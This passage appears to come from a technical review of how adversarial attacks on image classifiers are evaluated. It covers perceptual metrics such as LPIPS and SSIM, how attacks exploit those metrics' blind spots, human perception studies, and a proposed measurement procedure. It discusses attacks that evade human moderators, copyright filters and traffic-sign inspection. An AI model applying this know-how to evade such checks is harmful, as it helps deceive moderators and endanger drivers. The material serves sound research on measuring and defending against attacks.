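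Random transformations had not been enough to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that they protect LPIPS better because an attack on a classifier only has to change its final output, while an attack on LPIPS has to control activations throughout the network. That resistance did not extend to the transferred warps, which reversed 21% of rankings for E-LPIPS, more than three times the share for LPIPS with VGG.

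E-LPIPS may also underrate the black-and-white pixel pairs that a Wasserstein attack can produce. Some of its random transformations shrink the image by averaging blocks of pixels, so a black pixel and a white one on a grey background cancel out if they fall in the same block. With the published probabilities, this happens to an adjacent pair in about 22% of the randomly transformed versions. Discounting the pair in this way is reasonable for a distant viewer, but not for someone who enlarges the image.

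A later metric, *R-LPIPS* (2023), is a version of LPIPS trained on attacked images. This training improves its resistance to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks but provides no guarantee. *LipSim* (2023) provides a guarantee because it uses a network whose output cannot change by more than its input, measured in ℓ2. The LipSim paper also shows that DreamSim, another recent metric, is vulnerable to attack.

An ℓ2 guarantee is not well suited to Wasserstein attacks. The five black-and-white pairs on the 32×32 grey image have an ℓ2 norm of 1.6, and the roughly 500 specks possible on a 224×224 image at the same budget have a norm of about 11. A guarantee that covered the specks would also have to cover a change of about 13 brightness steps in every pixel of a greyscale image that size.

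### When the metric sets the limit

Some attacks use a similarity metric as their limit instead of a pixel norm or a Wasserstein budget. They search for the most damaging image that the metric still scores as close to the original. If the metric underrates some kinds of change, the attack will tend to use them, because it can make them larger without exceeding the limit. A metric that works well on ordinary distortions can therefore fail on images from an attack that uses it as the limit.

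Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks with LPIPS limits. The stronger one, which uses a penalty, maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where d is the LPIPS distance, ε is the limit and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after any round that ends outside the limit, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside, a final projection brings it back. The other attack takes the steps that raise the loss most for a given change in the metric's activations, with a projection after each step.

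They compared limits based on the attacked classifier's own activations with limits based on AlexNet's. The classifier was a ResNet-50 they had trained to resist perceptual attacks. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, with two projection methods.

| Attack | Network that sets the limit | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | The classifier itself | 43.3 | 49.7 |
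| Projected gradient | AlexNet | 45.2 | 28.7 |
| Penalty | The classifier itself | 39.6 | 53.8 |
| Penalty | AlexNet | 4.2 | 2.4 |

The penalty attack was far stronger under AlexNet's limit. This makes sense because an attack has to change the classifier's activations to change its answer. A limit on those activations restricts the attack directly, while a limit on AlexNet's activations permits changes that affect the classifier more than they affect AlexNet. The comparison is only approximate, since Laidlaw and colleagues set AlexNet's limit at 0.5 and the classifier's at 0.25 to account for AlexNet's larger distances.

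A different backbone therefore makes LPIPS less likely to respond to a change aimed at the classifier when researchers score a finished attack, but it can give the attack more room when LPIPS is the limit. In both cases, an LPIPS score below the limit shows only that the attack obeyed its constraint. People noticed one of these attacks almost twice as often as the other under the same large limit.

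Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, used SSIM to limit how much an attack can change an image. One of their MNIST examples shows why this can improve on pixel norms. Two altered versions of a 3 have almost identical ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances from the original, but the one with an SSIM of 0.39 is barely recognisable, while the one with an SSIM of 0.58 is easy to read.

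On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György's attack fooled three classifiers trained to resist attacks. When they required an SSIM of at least 0.9, its success rate against the strongest of these was about 20 percentage points higher than that of an earlier attack that limits ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. But the new attack is optimised to fool the classifier while keeping SSIM high, so this result isn't independent evidence of better visual quality. To judge visual quality, they rely on inspecting example images, and they report that changes were not truly imperceptible even at an SSIM of 0.95 or more.

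The SSIM formula shows how this can happen. As written in their paper, the limit uses one mean and one variance for the whole image. Take a 32×32 greyscale image whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2, and place five black-and-white pairs in a flat mid-grey area. The mean stays the same, and the pairs add 2.5/1,024 = 0.0024 to the variance. The score is

(2 × 0.04 + 0.0009) / (2 × 0.04 + 0.0024 + 0.0009) = 0.97

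An SSIM limit of 0.95 would allow eight such pairs. Contrast elsewhere in the picture offsets them in the formula but does not hide them from a viewer.

Selecting images by their score causes a milder version of the same problem. Hameed and György also ran an ordinary ℓ∞ attack for 20 steps and kept the successful image with the highest SSIM. This raised the success rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points when success required an SSIM of at least 0.8. The attack didn't use SSIM, but the selection favours images that SSIM overrates, so the final score is biased upwards as a measure of quality.

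## Attack success and perceptual quality as separate measurements

In a review of attacks that have no pixel-norm limit, Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers did not evaluate image quality at all, and that others relied on automated metrics alone. The argument for measuring attack success and perceptual quality separately has three premises:

1. Success depends on the altered file and the classifier.
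2. Visibility depends on the altered file, the observer, the display and anything the observer can compare the image with.
3. A researcher can swap the classifier without touching the file or the viewing conditions, and can change the viewing conditions without touching the file or the classifier.

Neither quantity therefore determines the other, so one number can't stand for both. But in practice, measuring one is good enough if success and visibility almost always rise and fall together.

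### Same file, different classifier or viewer

Fazlija and colleagues gave several classifiers the same altered images, all of which had fooled a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes. Against that ResNet-50, the recolouring attack NCF had a success rate of 92%, compared with 43% for ACA, which redraws the picture with an image generator. ViT-B/16, an ordinary classifier with a different architecture, correctly labelled 91.6% of the NCF images but only 34.8% of the ACA images. The ranking of the two attacks therefore depends on the classifier, although the images look the same in every test.

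Viewing conditions can also vary without changing the pixel values the classifier receives. The black-and-white pixel pairs from the earlier examples largely blur away at a normal viewing distance but become obvious when someone enlarges the picture eightfold.

Unlike a classifier's output, a person's rating of an image can depend on the other images in the test. In each of their experiments, Fazlija and colleagues mixed altered images with untouched photographs from one fixed pool, and people rated both on a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). The untouched photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four experiments, but only 0.59 when the altered images came from AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to spot. Different people took part in each experiment, but the rating probably fell because subtle changes made participants suspicious of every image.

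### Every combination occurs

An attack can succeed with a change that people rarely notice. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, an ℓ∞ attack that could change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255 cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 89.1% to 0%. People judged only 11% of the image pairs at this limit to be different.

An attack can also make a change that people rarely notice and still fail to fool the classifier. At the same limit of 4 steps, a classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks still labelled 55.7% of the images correctly. The pairs that Laidlaw and colleagues showed people came from attacks on this kind of hardened classifier.

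NCF had the highest success rate of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested, but its changes to the images were obvious. Its images received the lowest average rating, −1.69 on a scale whose lowest score is −2.

The remaining combination is an obvious change that has no effect on the classifier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a Wasserstein attack moves 0.4 from a white pixel to the black one beside it, so (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4). Both pixels change by 102 brightness steps, but after thresholding the classifier still receives (1, 0). An attacker could smear every stroke of the digit this way without changing the classifier's answer.

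If two neighbouring pixels are instead at 0.51 and 0.49, moving 0.02 from the first to the second swaps their values. Each pixel changes by about five steps, which is hard to see, but the classifier's input flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The smear used 20 times as much transport and had no effect.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes large changes that leave a model's label unchanged as the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples. It also notes that existing methods for measuring what people see under controlled changes have not yet been applied to these large changes.

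### When the true label changes

Sometimes an attack changes what the picture shows, as it did for many of the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered. For each digit, their algorithm, which did not use a classifier, searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, after allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments. It then moved the original towards that digit as far as the ℓ∞ limit permitted. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered.

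People gave a new label to 37% of the automatic images at the 0.4 limit and 21% at the 0.3 limit. The table shows how often four classifiers gave the new human label to images that had changed class at the 0.4 limit.

| Classifier | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No defence | 51% |
| ABS | 18% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks (limit 0.3) | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 8% |

ABS and Binary-ABS are defences designed for MNIST. By the usual measure, which counts the original label as correct, Binary-ABS keeps about 60% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at this limit. But on the images that changed class, it almost never predicted the new class. The usual measure counts these mistakes as correct, and it would count a classifier that agreed with people as fooled.

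Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers to resist ℓ∞ changes of increasing size. The larger the changes a classifier could resist, the less often it agreed with people on these images. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but the classifiers trained against large changes still did worse than one with no defence.

The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether its label still applies. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry, which changed the image by 23.2 in ℓ2 norm. An imperceptible perturbation of the same photograph was larger, at 24.3.

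The same problem can arise under a Wasserstein budget. Suppose a handwritten 4 has an open top and a total mass of 100, and closing the gap means moving 8 units of mass an average of 1.5 pixels. The transport cost is 12, which divided by the total mass gives a distance of 0.12. Many people would now read the digit as a 9, even though this distance is well within the MNIST budgets of up to 0.5 that Wu and colleagues tested. Anyone who tests such images on people should therefore ask them what the image shows as well as whether it looks altered.

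### Are stronger attacks simply easier to see?

One objection is that the two measurements go together in practice, because stronger attacks usually make more visible changes. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success does not correlate with how well the changes escape notice, but their results suggest otherwise. Across their six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and average human rating is −0.83. With so few attacks, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

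*Latent Transfer Attack* shows the same pattern within one method. The attack changes an image's compressed code instead of its pixels, using the compression network of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It optimises the code against one classifier, then tests the decoded image on that classifier and others. Every ten steps, it smooths the accumulated change in the code with a small Gaussian filter to suppress artefacts.

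The table shows the effect of adding or removing parts of the method. Success is the average over nine classifiers, including the one used for the optimisation. "Random resizing" means the attack optimises over many resized and cropped versions of the image, and the "soft limit" is a penalty on pixel changes above 16 steps out of 255.

| Version | Success | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress and decompress only | 10.2% | 26.0 dB | 0.118 |
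| Basic attack | 96.8% | 19.9 dB | 0.369 |
| Basic attack with smoothing | 82.0% | 23.0 dB | 0.204 |
| Random resizing | 98.1% | 19.3 dB | 0.387 |
| Random resizing and soft limit | 98.2% | 19.8 dB | 0.381 |
| Full method, with smoothing | 89.9% | 22.3 dB | 0.235 |

Smoothing the basic attack raises PSNR by about 3 dB and nearly halves LPIPS, but lowers the success rate by almost 15 percentage points. Strengthening the filter in the full method, by increasing its width from 0.3 to 1.2, also improves the image scores but lowers the success rate from 97.8% to 82.3%.

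This trade-off could be found only by measuring both attack success and perceptual quality, and it does not hold for every change to the method. Adding the soft limit to the version with random resizing slightly improved both image scores without reducing success. *DASH* (2025), which combines several attacks designed for different pixel norms, also reports higher success and better image scores than earlier attacks.

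The objection is weakest for comparisons between methods. *Latent Transfer Attack* includes a small study in which eight people saw images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original. The success rates in the next table are for attacks optimised on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Success | Judged original | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
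| P2FA | 83.4% | 11.5% | 26.9 dB |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 19.2% | 25.9 dB |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 57.0% | 23.3 dB |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 19.0% | 22.3 dB |

GI-FGSM and DiffAttack fool classifiers about equally often, but people accepted DiffAttack images three times as often. GI-FGSM and Latent Transfer Attack are about equally easy to spot, yet their success rates differ by almost 38 percentage points. Eight people are too few to establish small differences, but these are large. PSNR would not have been a good guide to what people notice, because it ranks P2FA first, and people caught P2FA images most often.

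*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* argues that the apparent conflict between attack success and image quality comes from comparing attacks at one fixed budget. At a budget of 16/255, stronger attacks look worse. But when the researchers varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger ones scored better on almost all the image metrics. A stronger attack can reach a given success rate with a smaller budget, so it distorts the image less.

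Strong attacks tend to push many pixels to the limit, which leaves coloured speckle and ringing along edges. Adding a penalty on the largest pixel change, with the budget fixed, improved LPIPS by 17% and NIQE by 14% on average, with equal or higher success. Both are automated metrics, so whether people would see the improvement is an open question.

An attack's strength is therefore at best a rough guide to how its images look, and barely a guide at all for individual images. Fazlija and colleagues counted how many of four further classifiers each altered image fooled, and compared that count with the image's human rating. Within each attack, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.16 and 0.08.

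### Does visibility matter if nobody looks?

If software sorts millions of images and no person ever sees them, an attacker gains nothing from subtle changes. This objection is correct for such systems, and a defender who tests only subtle attacks would underestimate the danger. Measuring appearance still matters in many other settings:

| Setting | Who sees the image | What to measure besides success |
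|---|---|---|
| Automatic sorting without review | Nobody | Nothing about appearance |
| Pirated video that must pass a copyright filter | Viewers on the attacker's side | Whether the video is still watchable |
| Upload that a moderator may check | Someone without the original | Detectability and naturalness |
| Altered traffic sign | Drivers and repair crews | Naturalness and legibility |
| Altered copy of a published photograph | People who can find the original | Fidelity |

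*Adversarial Wear and Tear* imitates damage such as rust and peeling paint, which would stay on a traffic sign until someone repaired or replaced it. The attack lasts only as long as people who pass the sign think the damage is ordinary.

When nobody will look at the image, a small Wasserstein budget is also hard to justify as a limit on the attacker, who could send a picture of static instead. Setting ε at 0.005 assumes that appearance matters, or at least that the content has to be preserved. Small changes are also worth studying because a classifier should not change its answer when a little brightness moves by one pixel, whether or not anyone is attacking it. For this purpose the change doesn't have to be invisible, but the true label must stay the same.

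### Comparing attacks at equal success or equal visibility

When two attacks are compared at equal budget, often neither is better overall, because one succeeds more often and the other is harder to see. The following table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of images on which each attack succeeds and the percentage that people flag as altered, with the same false-alarm rate throughout.

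| Budget | A succeeds | A flagged | B succeeds | B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.002 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.004 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.008 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 50 |

At a budget of 0.002, attack A succeeds more often than attack B, but people also flag its images more often. Comparing the attacks at equal success means using the rows where each reaches the same rate. A is better at 50% success, where people flag 10% of its images and 20% of B's, but B is better at 90% success, where they flag 50% of its images and 70% of A's.

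The ranking also reverses when the attacks are compared at equal visibility. If at most 10% of images may be flagged, A succeeds on 50% and B on 30%. If the limit is 50%, A succeeds on 80% and B on 90%. The curves cross at 70% success and 30% flagged, so in a paper that tests only one level, either attack could come out better depending on the level chosen.

The more useful comparison depends on whether visibility or success rate is fixed in practice. An attacker who has to get past a moderator starts from a tolerable detection rate, so it makes sense to compare attacks at equal visibility. Comparing them at equal success suits a designer who needs a given success rate and wants the cleanest images that achieve it.

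Laidlaw and colleagues made an early comparison of attacks at equal visibility by plotting each attack's success against how often people noticed it. Among the five conventional attacks, the ℓ2 attack was the strongest for its visibility, and the LPIPS-limited attacks they introduced were stronger still. However, they tested each attack on a classifier trained to resist it, so the results reflect both the attack's strength and how well the training worked.

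The two attacks by Demchenko and colleagues that differed so much in LPIPS were about equally successful. At the same limit, both reduced the detector's performance to the level of guessing or below, so the success figures alone would not have shown that difference.

### A measurement procedure

No published standard covers Wasserstein images specifically, but the following steps combine the better practices from recent work with checks that transport requires.

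Attack success should be measured on images that the classifier initially gets right, because otherwise its existing mistakes count as successes. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) attacks classifiers that infer where an image came from. In 14 of its 64 test cases, the classifier already gave the answer the attacker wanted, so the paper calculates success from the other 50.

Clipping can push an adversarial image over its Wasserstein budget, and heavy smoothing can leave most of the budget unused. Saving the image also rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which may erase very faint changes. The researcher should therefore reload the saved file, check its pixel range, compute the exact Wasserstein distance and the total mass in each channel, and run the classifier on it.

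*Latent Transfer Attack* shows why the nominal limit is not enough. If no value changes by more than 16 steps out of 255, PSNR can't be lower than 20 log₁₀(255/16), or about 24.0 dB. The attack's images average 22.3 dB, so at least some of them, and probably most, exceed the limit. The attack penalises larger changes but doesn't forbid them, which probably explains why its success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as the nominal limit rose from 4 to 32 steps.

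**3. Varying the budget and plotting success against detection** gives each attack a curve instead of a point. Readers can compare the curves at whatever level of success or visibility matters to them. They can also see where the curves cross, which results from a single budget can't show.

**4. A study should test people both with the original image and without it.** Testing with the original measures fidelity, and testing without it covers the more common case of an inspector who has only one image. Different people should take each test, because someone who has seen the original will remember it. The study should report the on-screen image size, especially for enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures.

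SCOOTER, the framework by Fazlija and colleagues, is a good model for a test in which participants rate images without seeing the originals. Participants must first pass a colour-vision check and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rate 50 real images, 50 modified images and six attention checks. About 50 participants are enough to evaluate one attack, at a cost of roughly £215.

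The framework also requires evidence that altered images look like real ones. Researchers set a tolerance in advance, 0.2 rating points in either direction, and call the images equivalent only if the data rule out a larger gap. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a very small study would fail to find one for almost any attack. None of the six attacks passed this test. AdvPP came closest, but its images averaged 1.1 points below real ones.

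Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a cheaper judge, at under $5 per attack. It was useful for obvious changes, but it rated AdvPP images 0.50 on average, on the "real" side of the scale, while people rated them −0.52. A newer model might do better, but researchers would have to compare its ratings of subtle attacks with people's before relying on it.

A reasonable set of metrics draws on different families and includes one pixel-based score, one structural score, LPIPS with a backbone unlike the attacked classifier, and one score that needs no original image. If the scores disagree, the researcher should look at the images and find out why. A claim about human perception would still need a separate evaluation, as *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* notes.

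Metrics that compare whole sets of images need extra care because an attack's success rate can affect its score. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the statistics of the altered set with those of a real set. In the results from Fazlija and colleagues, NCF got by far the best Fréchet score, although people found its images the most obviously altered. The sets contained only successful images, so NCF had about 2,700 and AdvPP, which got the worst score, had about 240. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, which probably explains much of the ranking. Using the same number of images for each attack, made from the same originals, would remove the problem.

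**6. Include harmless changes that conserve mass.** These show how much of the damage comes from moving brightness at all. Demchenko and colleagues compared their attacks with JPEG compression, blur and noise, but compression and noise can change the total brightness. For a Wasserstein attack, better controls are:

- the attack's own transport plan with the moves reversed
- random moves between neighbouring pixels with the same total cost
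- a blend of the original with a slightly blurred copy, where no brightness leaves the frame

The Wasserstein distance of the blend is proportional to the share of the blurred copy, so it is easy to match to the budget. If people notice the random moves as often as the attack, the budget is too large for the changes to be invisible. If the classifier also fails as often on the random moves as on the attack, the attack does not exploit any special weakness.

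**7. Reporting the spread, the worst cases and the overlap.** A good average can hide a few images that would give the attack away. If 5% of the altered images are obvious and an attacker submits 50, the chance that at least one is obvious is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Publishing the images that people flagged most often would also show which artefact is responsible, such as specks in the sky.

The two average rates also don't show how many images both fool the classifier and escape notice. If an attack succeeds on 60% of images and people miss the changes in 60%, the share that does both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Researchers can count this share if they record both outcomes for every image. They should report it alongside the separate rates, because a share of 45% could come from an attack that people never notice but that usually fails, or from one that nearly always succeeds but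 that people notice half the time.
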